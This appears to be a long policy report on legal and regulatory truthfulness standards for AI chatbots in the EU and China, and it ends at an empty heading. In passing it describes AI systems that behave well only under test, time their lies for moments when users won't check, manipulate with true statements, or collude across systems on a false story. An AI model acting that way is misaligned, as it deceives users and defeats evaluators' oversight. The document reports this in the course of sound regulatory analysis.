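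*Truthfulness standards and credibility* also argues that a chatbot needs to know a user well to avoid misleading them, but that this knowledge lets it predict when the user will not ask a follow-up question and save its falsehoods for those moments. The paper therefore argues that skilled questioning before release is more promising than detection afterwards, though it allows that even rare detection could deter lies if the penalties were high enough.

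### Choosing between certification and adjudication

A regulator could enforce the standard by certifying systems before release, ruling on complaints afterwards, or both. Evans and colleagues compare what each approach would require.

| | Certification | Adjudication |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Full access to the system before release | Records of statements and their context |
| Technical ability | A way to assess how truthful a whole system is | A way to assess many individual statements quickly |
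| Wider conditions | People treat certified systems differently from uncertified ones | Many statements are open to challenge, and breaches lead to penalties |
| Institutional needs | Assurance that the released system is the one tested | The means to gather local evidence about disputed statements |
| Main risks | Certifiers block new designs they cannot assess, or demand "brainwashed" systems | Adjudicators suppress original ideas or censor particular claims |

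Certification becomes expensive when falsehoods are rare. If a system states a negligent falsehood once in a thousand answers, certifiers would need to check thousands of answers to estimate the rate, so they would have to automate much of the work. Test conversations may also differ from real ones. A dishonest developer could build a system that behaves well until it detects a particular situation, much as Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests but exceeded the limits on the road.

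Adjudication deals with real conversations but depends on complaints, so it can miss falsehoods that nobody reports. Evans and colleagues suggest also searching each new system's first few hundred conversations for falsehoods, with the users' consent. Cheap software could screen suspicious statements, leaving full investigations for the uncertain cases. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of AI-driven persuasion, adds that AI adjudicators could defend people against persuasive systems by checking claims after those systems make them.

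The evaluating body would hear evidence from the company and the AI system, and publish its reasons in at least some cases. It would treat many of its findings as provisional and, where feasible, reverse a penalty if a supposed falsehood turned out to be true. Evans and colleagues draw on courts, which let each side argue and appeal, Wikipedia, which is updated quickly, and prediction markets, which reward people for accurate forecasts. They do not choose between these models, and recommend starting with small experiments. They also leave open whether the standard should be voluntary, with a certificate to attract customers, or compulsory within an app store, an industry or a country. A wider compulsory scheme would do more damage if political interests captured the body that runs it.

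### When a falsehood is useful

Some falsehoods benefit people, such as the fiction in novels and the simplified explanations teachers give. Readers and pupils can still benefit when they know that these are not strictly true, so Evans and colleagues would have the system warn them first, for example by saying that it is about to tell a story. The warning would cover only what a listener would expect it to, so it would not excuse a false statement a week later.

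This answer has two gaps. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* points out that someone could have a system write false stories with a warning attached, then delete the warning and publish them. *Truthfulness standards and credibility* observes that fiction can change people's beliefs about the real world even when they know it is fiction, so a system could influence users with stories that contain no false claims about real events.

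Other falsehoods work only if the listener believes them. An AI assistant might lie to protect its owner's privacy or a whistleblower's identity, a counselling system might lie to stop a patient from harming themselves, and almost anyone might tell a white lie about a friend's haircut. Evans and colleagues would have the system refuse to answer in many such cases. The refusal has to be consistent. If an assistant says "no" when its owner is not looking for a new job but declines to comment when its owner is, declining reveals the job search. Social norms could discourage people from asking an assistant about its owner's private life, and a law could forbid some questions.

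An AI system can keep a secret by declining to answer, but declining works badly for questions about someone's haircut, since few people would want an assistant that never comments on anyone's appearance. A strict standard would end white lies by AI systems, as Anthropic already tries to do for Claude through its constitution.

For the remaining cases, Evans and colleagues would consider licensed exceptions. Police might use an untruthful system undercover with a court order, and researchers could build untruthful systems to study them. Lawmakers could write the exceptions in from the start or add each one after evaluating it. Either way, the system might still have to be truthful about when it is allowed to lie.

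### Errors that most systems share

The comparison test assumes that when one system makes an avoidable mistake, most others will get the answer right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested AI models on multiple-choice legal questions, gives reason to doubt this. On average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

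The result of the comparison test therefore depends on which systems evaluators choose. The majority vote was wrong on about 16% of the questions, and a company whose chatbot gave the same wrong answer could argue in defence that its competitors made the same mistake. If one correct system were enough to prove negligence, almost no error would be excusable, although even the best model got nearly one question in ten wrong.

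Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models share some confident errors, though it compared them on only 46 questions, too few to be sure.

The benchmark test is less vulnerable to shared errors, because evaluators train the benchmark systems on their own scores and can teach those systems to recognise a popular misconception. A newly discovered shared error would still count as "false, but not negligent" until the benchmark's next update. Another option, taken from negligence law, is to ask whether the company omitted a reasonable precaution, a test that a whole industry can fail at once. The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models"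 Lawsuits Against AI Companies* suggests, for example, that a company might be negligent if it does not check that the quotations its program gives exist.

### Caveats and silence

Because the standard allows tentative statements, companies could protect themselves by adding caveats to everything. Evans and colleagues expect customers to resist this, since people see a chatbot's caveats far more often than they see a website's terms of service. A system with few caveats would also be more informative, because its caveats would mark the answers that are really uncertain. Their expectation seems plausible for a chatbot that people choose, but less so for one that an insurer or airline imposes on its customers.

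Deciding which answers need a caveat may also be hard. In an online discussion of the proposal by Evans and colleagues, one reader objected that people often disagree about whether a claim is controversial.

*Truthfulness standards and credibility* argues that caveats can themselves mislead. If a system that is clearly well informed about vaccines says it has no idea whether a vaccine is safe, although most experts think it is safe, many listeners will conclude that something is wrong with the vaccine. Listeners may also learn to ignore caveats. If a chatbot is right 80% of the time when it claims "very low confidence", they will start to take that phrase to mean 80%. Some may use software that shortens answers and removes the caveats, so they would read a different text from the one evaluators approved.

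The standard also doesn't require systems to answer, although Evans and colleagues say that developers must aim for usefulness as well as truthfulness. A travel chatbot that lists a country's entry requirements but omits the visa requirement has made no false statement, unless evaluators read the list as a claim to be complete. Regulators would need to measure how often systems refuse to answer or omit relevant information, as well as how often they are wrong.

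### Costs and misplaced trust

Someone has to pay for more truthful models, for the evaluators and for enforcement. Evans and colleagues argue that this expense should be compared with the burden on users of checking every important answer themselves, work that grows with each new statement. A standard would be expensive at first but could then make most of that checking unnecessary. This argument probably understates the running costs, since a benchmark must be rebuilt regularly to keep up with AI. Evans and colleagues also warn that if evading the rule is cheaper than complying, the rule will hurt honest companies most, so the expected penalty must exceed the cost of compliance.

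The burden would also differ between industries. A car manufacturer can easily verify a claim about fuel consumption. A public health agency whose chatbot said in mid-2020 that COVID-19 was airborne would have run a much greater risk of breaching the standard, although the claim was true and important.

A successful standard could also make the remaining errors more dangerous. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) describes an "accuracy paradox" in which people check a system less as it becomes more accurate. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time and users check 80% of its answers, so they accept a falsehood in 1% of cases. If the error rate falls to 1% but users check only 10% of answers, they accept a falsehood in 0.9% of cases. The chatbot makes a fifth as many errors, but its users are hardly better protected, and they may be relying on it for more serious decisions. Evans and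 colleagues accept that this could happen, but reply that the standard would probably still reduce harm overall and that high-stakes uses should have additional safeguards.

Users would also place more trust in statements the standard does not cover. Li and colleagues give the example of advertising inside an apparently neutral answer, where the product, price and link may all be correct. *Truthfulness standards and credibility* compares this to a strong chess program that is barred from giving checkmate with its queen but would still beat almost everyone. A system trained to sell could likewise learn to rely on true statements once false ones were penalized. Several systems could also tell a false story together, each stating a part that is not negligent on its own.

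The critique concludes that such a standard would do more harm than good in the near term, partly because it would in practice reward systems for seeming credible to evaluators. It suggests calling certified systems "credible" instead of "truthful" and showing users examples of the manipulation that a certificate does not rule out. The conclusion depends on how much manipulation would shift from false statements to true ones, which nobody has measured. If false statements mislead people much more effectively than true ones, banning them would help even if companies adapted.

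### How later researchers have used the proposal

Truthfulness as a separate requirement has spread further than the detailed test for negligence. The *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (2024) requires truthfulness and agrees that a system can produce falsehoods without knowing anything. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists truthfulness and honesty as subjects for research, not as legal duties. It notes that honesty has no workable definition when researchers cannot tell what a model assesses as true. This supports Evans and colleagues' decision not to rely on a system's beliefs.

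Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, disagree with that decision. They define an honest act as one that gives other people good reason to trust the speaker to cooperate with them. By this definition, misleading truths are dishonest, and negligent falsehoods already are too, because the speaker lacks adequate evidence for them. Strategic delusion, or adopting a convenient false belief, is also dishonest because it is part of a larger plan to deceive. They also make the acceptable risk of error depend on what the listener stands to lose, so a chatbot would need better evidence for a claim about visa rules than for a restaurant recommendation.

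Nejati-Mehr and colleagues' account of honesty covers more of what people dislike about deceptive AI, but it would be harder to enforce. They hold that honesty applies only to systems it is appropriate to treat as persons, and they take no position on whether any AI system could be one. The requirements of honesty also depend on the speaker's social role, and a general chatbot's role is often unclear. A regulator using their definition would have to decide whether the chatbot was acting as a salesperson, an adviser or a friend before deciding whether it had been honest.

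## Does European law already oblige AI providers to make their systems tell the truth?

European law does not require a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT to tell the truth, although several rules come close for particular uses or subjects. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) searched European law for a general duty, found only narrow ones, and proposed a new duty for language model providers. Evans and colleagues would judge false statements one at a time, but Wachter and colleagues worry more about what happens to a society's shared knowledge when millions of people rely on slightly wrong answers.

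### What counts as careless speech

Wachter and colleagues call such answers "careless speech", meaning plausible, confident AI output that contains inaccuracies or misleading or biased content. The prompt has to call for facts, and an average user has to be likely to take the answer as factual. Even a question about the best way to cook a steak qualifies, because a good answer refers to real cooking techniques. The answer must also have at least one of these faults:

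- It contains false or invented facts.
- It relies on one viewpoint or school of thought, especially where there is a well-known debate.
- It is correct but omits context that the reader needs.
- It gives no sign of uncertainty where the evidence is thin or the model's answers vary.
- It gives no sources for its factual claims.
- It gives references that do not come from the texts they name.
- It summarises a source inaccurately.

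An answer can therefore be careless without containing a false sentence. For example, a student might ask a chatbot for the main theories of justice and get an accurate description of only Western ones. Evans and colleagues' standard would not cover that answer, but the definition of careless speech does.

In December 2023, Wachter and colleagues asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot why Boris Johnson had been indicted. Johnson never had been, but the chatbot invented a scandal and linked to a news story about the separate troubles of Johnson and Donald Trump. Wachter and colleagues worry more about subtler mistakes that only an expert would notice. They quote a retired American judge, Herbert Dixon, who described how ChatGPT attributed a sentence about judges' duties to Rule 2.3 of a model code of conduct. The closest wording is in Rule 2.5, and Dixon was unsure whether to call such a small error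 a hallucination.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for speech meant to convince without regard for truth. Wachter and colleagues think this describes an unconstrained language model well, but not a commercial chatbot, which its provider has trained to be accurate as well as helpful, harmless and profitable. They attribute the carelessness about truth to the provider's design decisions, since a program cannot care about anything.

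False output misleads individual users and, in the longer term, harms public knowledge. A model tends to repeat the account that appears most often in its training text, so minority accounts may gradually disappear from view. Safeguards against hateful content can make this worse if they stop a model from discussing a genocide at all. Errors can also spread from one model to the next. An American teenager who did not speak Scots wrote much of the Scots-language Wikipedia by using a dictionary to replace English words with Scots ones. When Wachter and colleagues asked ChatGPT to reply in Scots in January 2024, its reply resembled English written in a comic accent.

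These examples make the mechanism believable, but they do not show how large the harm is. Much of the evidence that models deteriorate when they train on other models' output came from image systems. The paper predicts the same effect across public debate but does not demonstrate it, and it acknowledges that nobody can yet give a full account of the collective harm.

### Existing duties to tell the truth

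Human rights law does not impose a general duty to tell the truth. Freedom of expression protects incorrect statements unless they infringe someone else's rights, such as the right to reputation. The European Court of Human Rights has ruled that people have no right to protection from false news, and it declines to settle historical disputes. However, Wachter and colleagues found duties in particular fields.

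| Field | Existing duty | Why it mostly misses a general chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Journalism | Give the public accurate and impartial information | It is unclear whether a chatbot's provider is a journalist or publisher, although courts define "journalist" broadly |
| Advertising | Describe products accurately and do not mislead consumers | Most of a chatbot's answers do not advertise anything |
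| Research | Report findings honestly and do not fabricate results | The main international texts are not binding, and a duty on a company's laboratory might not reach its products |
| Education | Teach in an objective, critical and pluralistic way | The duty falls on states and schools, though it might extend to a chatbot built for teaching |
| Archives and libraries | Keep accurate records | National laws impose this on institutions, not on software companies |

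Most of these duties bind public bodies or members of a profession. A professional who uses a chatbot keeps the duty, so an advertiser remains responsible for false copy even if a model wrote it. The duty is easiest to extend to the provider when a system has one job. A chatbot that decides how urgently patients need care does much the same work as a clinician, so similar obligations make sense. ChatGPT is used for many kinds of task, so no single profession's rules fit it.

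Medical chatbots are an example of the gap. The law has rules for websites that publish medical information and for doctors who advise patients. A medical chatbot draws on the same written sources as the website but gives personal, persuasive advice like the doctor, and neither set of rules was written for that combination.

Among the free-expression duties, Wachter and colleagues consider those on archives and libraries the most promising model, because people may come to use chatbots as a store of knowledge. They also note that the EU can restrict business freedom in the public interest. The EU's Court of Justice has upheld a rule that stopped wine sellers from advertising wine as "easily digestible". To apply the same reasoning to careless speech, lawmakers would have to show that its risks are comparable to a danger to public health, which would be difficult on present evidence. Wachter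 and colleagues are also encouraged by a German ruling that held Google responsible for defamatory autocomplete suggestions, but it required Google to act only after a complaint.

### A duty to minimise careless speech

Wachter and colleagues propose giving providers of both general-purpose and specialised language models a legal duty to minimise careless speech. Providers would have to bring their models closer to "ground truth", meaning reliable sources and established facts, and draw on diverse and representative sources instead of whatever appears most often online. They would report to public institutions and civil society on how they had done this. Wachter told the University of Oxford (2024) that companies currently have more incentive to limit their liability and maximise profit than to make the technology more truthful.

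Under the proposal, no single public or private body would decide what is true. The paper follows the philosopher Jürgen Habermas in treating truth-seeking as a procedure in which people can question claims as equals, without coercion or deception. Companies would consult local people on especially contentious subjects, and members of the public would help retrain models and set their safeguards. The paper describes OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme, which paid teams to develop ways for the public to shape its models, as a step in the right direction. It opposes letting AI companies oversee such work alone, because they would then control which answers are acceptable.

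The proposal is mainly a duty of effort, whereas Evans and colleagues propose a standard for outputs. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong year for a treaty. Evaluators applying the standard against negligent falsehoods would judge that statement by itself, and the company's general diligence would be no defence. A regulator enforcing the duty to minimise careless speech would look at how the company chose its sources, tested its model and consulted the public, and one wrong date would prove little. This approach suits the collective harm that Wachter and colleagues describe, because nobody can detect a bias towards one school of thought from a single answer. It would help a customer like Moffatt less, but Wachter and colleagues deliberately leave individual losses to existing law.

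Wachter and colleagues define carelessness very broadly. One of their examples of a factual prompt is a question about the year of President Kennedy's assassination. Read literally, their list would make the correct answer, "1963", careless because it cites no source. A law would need to specify how many such faults are acceptable and which matter most, but the proposal sets neither a threshold nor a penalty. Wachter and colleagues concede that people can reasonably disagree about whether a particular answer is careless, which is a bigger problem for a rule backed by fines than for a research concept.

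Accuracy and diversity can also conflict. Including more viewpoints improves an answer about the causes of a war, but giving equal space to the claim that vaccines cause autism would mislead people. The paper calls for both ground truth and plurality without explaining which should prevail. It also doesn't say who would take part in the democratic process or what would happen if the participants were wrong. The paper criticizes language models for turning truth into a matter of majority opinion, but a poorly designed consultation could do the same.

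Even so, the proposal is attractive because it regulates decisions that providers control and would let a regulator act without anyone having to prove a personal loss. Environmental law often works similarly for harms that build up slowly.

### Accuracy under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act explicitly requires accuracy only of systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring or policing. Article 15 requires these systems to maintain an "appropriate level" of accuracy throughout their life. Providers must state that level, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use.

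A tool that helps judges research the law is on the high-risk list, so its provider would have to test how often it invents cases and tell the court the result. The Act does not set a maximum error rate. If the provider properly declares that 3% of citations are wrong, and that rate is appropriate for the tool's purpose, a litigant cannot show a breach of Article 15 just by pointing to one wrong citation. The article therefore imposes a duty of effort and a duty to disclose. It also requires providers of systems that continue learning after release to limit the risk that biased outputs will influence later ones, which is a small-scale version of the problem that worries Wachter and colleagues.

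A company that adapts a general chatbot for judges takes on the duties of a high-risk provider, but offering the same chatbot to the public does not by default trigger those duties, even if people ask it legal questions. Under the Act's original timetable, the high-risk rules would have applied to tools for judges from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as courts and recruitment.

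Under separate rules, all providers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested their models, and providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public. Wachter and colleagues found that none of these duties required truthful output, and doubted that regulators would treat careless speech as a systemic risk.

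The code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, largely supports them. It names four risks that signatories with the most powerful models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Hallucination appears only in an appendix, in a list of tendencies that could contribute to a systemic risk. Signatories should consider whether false answers could contribute to such a risk, but they do not promise to keep false answers below any particular rate. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it.

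Other parts of the Act do little more to require truthfulness. Its ban on deceptive techniques covers only those that cause or are likely to cause serious harm, and its rule that people must know when they are talking to a chatbot does not require the chatbot's answers to be accurate.

### False statements about people

Data protection law is stricter, but it covers only information about people. Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Companies must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. A regulator need not prove intent to deceive or financial loss. If Air Canada's chatbot had operated in Europe and told someone that Moffatt was a fraudster, this requirement would have been relevant. It would not have applied to the false refund rule, which was not about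 a person.

The Austrian privacy group noyb has brought two complaints against OpenAI on this basis. In the first, from April 2024, a public figure objected that ChatGPT kept getting his date of birth wrong. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it could block answers about him but could not correct the date alone.

The second complaint concerned a much more damaging falsehood. Fortune (2025) reported that when Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. OpenAI later updated its model, and the claim no longer appeared. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* explains that noyb was not satisfied because the false information might still be in the data behind the model, where Holmen could not check whether OpenAI had deleted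 it. noyb wants the regulator to make OpenAI delete the defamatory answer and train its model further so that it stops producing such errors.

The request to delete the output is hard to carry out because a language model, unlike a database, may have no entry about Holmen to change. OpenAI can suppress a known falsehood or give the model access to better sources, but neither guarantees that the model will not invent another falsehood. The dispute therefore depends partly on what counts as a "reasonable step" when a company cannot guarantee accuracy.

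Warning users that an AI system can make mistakes probably does not satisfy the accuracy principle in European data protection law. In May 2024, European data protection regulators' joint taskforce on ChatGPT took the preliminary view that such warnings are helpful but not sufficient, because users are likely to believe what ChatGPT tells them about people, whether or not it is true.

No regulator has yet decided either of noyb's complaints. Under the GDPR, one national regulator usually leads on cross-border cases, and Ireland is responsible for these because OpenAI has its main European establishment there. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records that the first complaint moved from Austria to the Irish Data Protection Commission, which passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. The case list in noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* shows it was still pending in October 2026. noyb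 filed the second complaint, Holmen's, in Norway in March 2025. The Irish regulator had taken the lead by June 2025, and the case was still open in late November 2026.

That arrangement also led the Court of Rome to annul the one large fine in this area on 18 March 2026. Italy's data protection authority had fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, mainly over its legal basis for using personal data, its information for users, a data breach and the lack of age checks. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that no other European regulator had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that the court ruled only on jurisdiction and never examined the alleged violations. It held that the Italian authority had lost its power to decide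 the case once OpenAI's Irish establishment was recognised. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis on the European Law Blog, finds that conclusion unpersuasive.

Regulators have had more effect through pressure than through final decisions. The Cross-Border Data Forum notes that after Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and age checks within weeks. None of those changes made ChatGPT's statements about people more accurate. For now, the accuracy principle is Europe's strictest rule on what a general chatbot says, but it is unclear how firmly regulators will enforce it.

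### What consumer law requires

When a business uses a chatbot to answer customers, European consumer law already comes close to setting a standard for the chatbot's output. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids businesses from giving false information that is likely to make an average consumer take a decision about a product that they would not otherwise have taken. In a 2015 case against the cable company UPC, the EU's Court of Justice held that this could cover a wrong answer to a single customer, even if the mistake was unintentional. UPC had told a Hungarian subscriber the wrong end date for a billing period, and he paid for longer than he needed to. A business whose chatbot gave the same answer would presumably break the same rule, as would an airline whose chatbot misstated its refund policy.

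Most questions people ask ChatGPT or DeepSeek are not about the provider's own products, so regulators have concentrated on how providers describe their systems' reliability. Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case against the Chinese company DeepSeek in April 2025. The authority alleged that DeepSeek had not told users clearly enough that its chatbot could hallucinate (AGCM, 2025). The only on-screen notices said that its answers were AI-generated and "for reference only", and they appeared in English even when the user wrote in Italian.

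DeepSeek replied that no company had found a way to eliminate hallucinations and that its users already had enough information. It nevertheless offered four commitments, which the authority made binding on 16 December 2025:

- A permanent notice in Italian, below the chat box and on the sign-up page, telling users to always check answers because they may contain inaccuracies.
- A further notice inside answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance.
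- A full Italian translation of its terms of use, including the section on hallucinations.
- Work to reduce the number of hallucinations, by filtering training data, training the model on specialised questions and answers, and giving it access to current, authoritative sources.

DeepSeek had 90 days to carry out these commitments, which have no end date. The authority closed the case without finding an infringement. If DeepSeek breaks the commitments, it faces a fine of €10,000 to €10 million, and repeated breaches could lead to a suspension of its business for up to 30 days.

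The fourth commitment is unusual because it concerns the answers themselves. But DeepSeek did not agree to a target or a test, so the authority would find it hard to show that the company had done too little. The authority considered the notices sufficient to resolve its complaint and treated the technical work as a welcome addition. General warnings had weak effects in the experiments that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, so Italian users may gain more from the technical work than from the notices.

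In April 2026 the authority announced similar outcomes for the French company Mistral and for NOVA AI, a service that gives access to several chatbots. AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026) reports that permanent warnings now appear below the chat windows. Of the three companies, only DeepSeek is described in the announcement as promising to invest in reducing hallucinations. A document on the NOVA AI case from Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM (2026), explains why a missing warning can break consumer law even when a chatbot is free. Choosing one chatbot over another is a commercial decision, and people who do not know about hallucinations may make it wrongly believing that they can fully rely on the answers.

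The two Italian regulators disagreed about which law applied to DeepSeek. The communications regulator claimed the case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, because it thought DeepSeek worked like a search engine. AGCM objected that web search was only an optional feature. As a test, it typed "Hello, how are you?" in Italian into both Google and DeepSeek. Google returned results about a Dalida song with that title, while DeepSeek answered that it was well and asked how the user was.

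The classification matters because the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to public health. Wachter and colleagues also doubted that it covers a standalone chatbot, because the Act was written for services that carry other people's content. They thought a social network or search engine could be directly responsible for misinformation produced by its built-in chatbot. Subtle errors might still not be covered, because the related codes focus on matters such as elections, pandemics and foreign interference.

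### Product liability

The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so someone harmed by a defective system can claim compensation without proving the company was careless. The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

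The directive covers death and physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, except property and data used only for work. It does not cover purely financial loss or damage to reputation. A patient poisoned by an invented drug dose might have a claim, but Moffatt would not, and Holmen would need to show a recognised psychological injury. Wachter and colleagues pointed out, when the directive was still a draft, that being misinformed would not by itself qualify as damage. They also examined a proposed AI Liability Directive, which might have helped some victims prove fault, but the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

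Even the poisoned patient's claim could face an objection, because information is not a product according to the directive's preamble. In 2021, the Court of Justice similarly held under the old directive that wrong advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. A chatbot's provider could argue that the chatbot's answers are also only information. The patient could reply that producing answers is what the software does, so a program that recommends poisonous doses is unsafe in its ordinary use.

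The patient's argument seems stronger because a chatbot generates its own advice, while a newspaper only carries a columnist's. Courts have not yet decided the point. If they accept the argument, a notice telling users to check every answer will not necessarily protect the provider. The preamble also says that warnings alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

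## What does China require of generated content, and how is it checked?

In April 2023, the Chinese central government's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) proposed that generated content "shall be true and accurate". The government dropped that standard three months later. The final version, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), took effect on 15 August and requires only effective measures to increase the accuracy and reliability of generated content. The same article bans certain political content in much firmer terms, and the official test procedure covers that content far more thoroughly than ordinary mistakes.

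### From a guaranteed result to a duty of effort

The draft created an obligation of result, the strictest kind of output standard. If a chatbot described a nonexistent university campus, its provider would have been in breach, whatever precautions it had taken. Article 4(5) of the Interim Measures imposes a duty of effort, so a regulator must also ask what the provider did to prevent such errors. Results may still matter a little, since a measure that never reduces errors would be hard to call "effective".

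Article 4(5) also ties the duty to the type of service, so regulators can expect more from a medical chatbot than from a tool for writing stories. The draft did not distinguish between types of service. In DigiChina's collection of expert reactions, *How will China’s Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said the draft's requirement that outputs be true and accurate made sense for language models but not for AI-generated images.

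Related provisions became milder too.

| Subject | April draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to increase accuracy and reliability |
| Training data (Article 7) | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to increase these qualities |
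| Banned falsehoods | "False information" | "Fake and harmful information" |
| Correcting the model | Within three months, for any content that breaks the Measures | No deadline, and only for illegal content |
| Penalties where other laws set none | Warnings, suspension and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings and suspension |

The duty to correct has narrowed since the draft, under which a user's report of any untrue answer could have triggered an obligation to retrain the model. An ordinary mistake, such as an error about a train timetable, no longer triggers that obligation.

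The change to Article 7 matters because developers collect much of their training text from the open internet, and nobody can guarantee that this text is true. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told DigiChina that the draft's demands would probably make it hard for Chinese developers to assemble datasets large enough to compete. Kalai and colleagues' proof about training on accurate text implies that even perfect data would not have guaranteed true answers.

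The official questions and answers on the Measures, in the Fushun Public Security Bureau's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, give no reason for the new wording on accuracy, though they emphasise innovation and "inclusive and prudent" supervision. In *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, attribute the relaxation to industry feedback and the technical limits of current systems.

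The public record suggests that industry pressure is the most likely explanation for the changes between the draft and the final text, although no official has confirmed it. Sun and Zeng's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* reports that companies and lawyers doubted whether anyone could ensure the authenticity of training data drawn from the internet or generated by other AI systems. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the truth requirement a potentially insurmountable hurdle. Kimball Chen, a student editor at DigiChina, pointed out that the draft did not specify whether an incomplete answer could count as true. Sun and Zeng's later comparison of the two texts, *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, names Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime among the companies whose comments seem to have influenced the final version. The Cyberspace Administration of China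 (CAC), the internet regulator, issued the draft alone, but six other agencies, including ministries that promote technology and industry, joined it in issuing the final text.

### Filing and the national standard

The Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a company's internal chatbot. Article 17 requires a provider to carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The draft would have required this of every service offered to the public. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had completed registration with the CAC, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, a study by CEIAS, a Central European research institute on Asia.

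The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, describes how to test a service. It took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, so it does not formally bind companies, but it is meant to support the filing process. Its drafters included Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

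The standard lists 31 risks in generated content:

- Eight breaches of "socialist core values", including incitement to subversion or separatism, pornography, and "false and harmful information".
- Nine kinds of discrimination.
- Five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property.
- Seven violations of other people's rights, including defamation.
- Two failures of services with higher safety requirements, such as medical, counselling and financial services. One is inaccurate content "grossly inconsistent with common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception". The other is unreliable content, which contains no gross error but cannot help the user.

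Each provider builds its own banks of test questions and updates them at least once a month. An evaluator draws random samples from them.

| What the evaluator tests | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people, and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers |
| Whether the model refuses what it should | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
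| Whether it answers what it should | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |
| Accuracy and reliability in general | None | None | Company documents describe technical measures to improve them |

Accuracy carries little weight in the main test. The question bank needs only 20 questions on gross inaccuracy, so a sample of 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 would contain about ten of them. A medical chatbot could get all ten wrong and lose about one percentage point, unless evaluators also found gross errors in its other answers. By contrast, the bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the eight types of breach of socialist core values, or 400 in total. A model that failed every question of this type would fail about a fifth of the sample and could not pass.

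An ordinary factual error by a general chatbot may not count in this test, because the inaccuracy category concerns specialised services and gross errors. A separate clause requires every provider to use technical measures that reduce errors and bring content closer to common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception. But the evaluator checks compliance with that clause by reading the company's documents, and nobody has to measure how often the chatbot is wrong. A chatbot that errs in 2% of its answers and one that errs in 20% could therefore both pass with similar paperwork.

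"Mainstream perception" is also an odd measure of accuracy, because a popular misconception would meet it and a true claim that most people reject might not.

The rules for labelled training examples are also stricter about illegal content than about inaccuracy. Staff must relabel a batch if a spot check finds inaccurate content, but the provider must discard the batch if the check finds illegal or "unhealthy" content.

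It is uncertain how closely companies follow these requirements. *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expresses doubt that companies rushing to release new models will heed the guidelines. A company that writes its own test questions has some freedom to choose easy ones, although regulators and outside evaluators can use the standard to run their own tests.

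### The Hangzhou ruling

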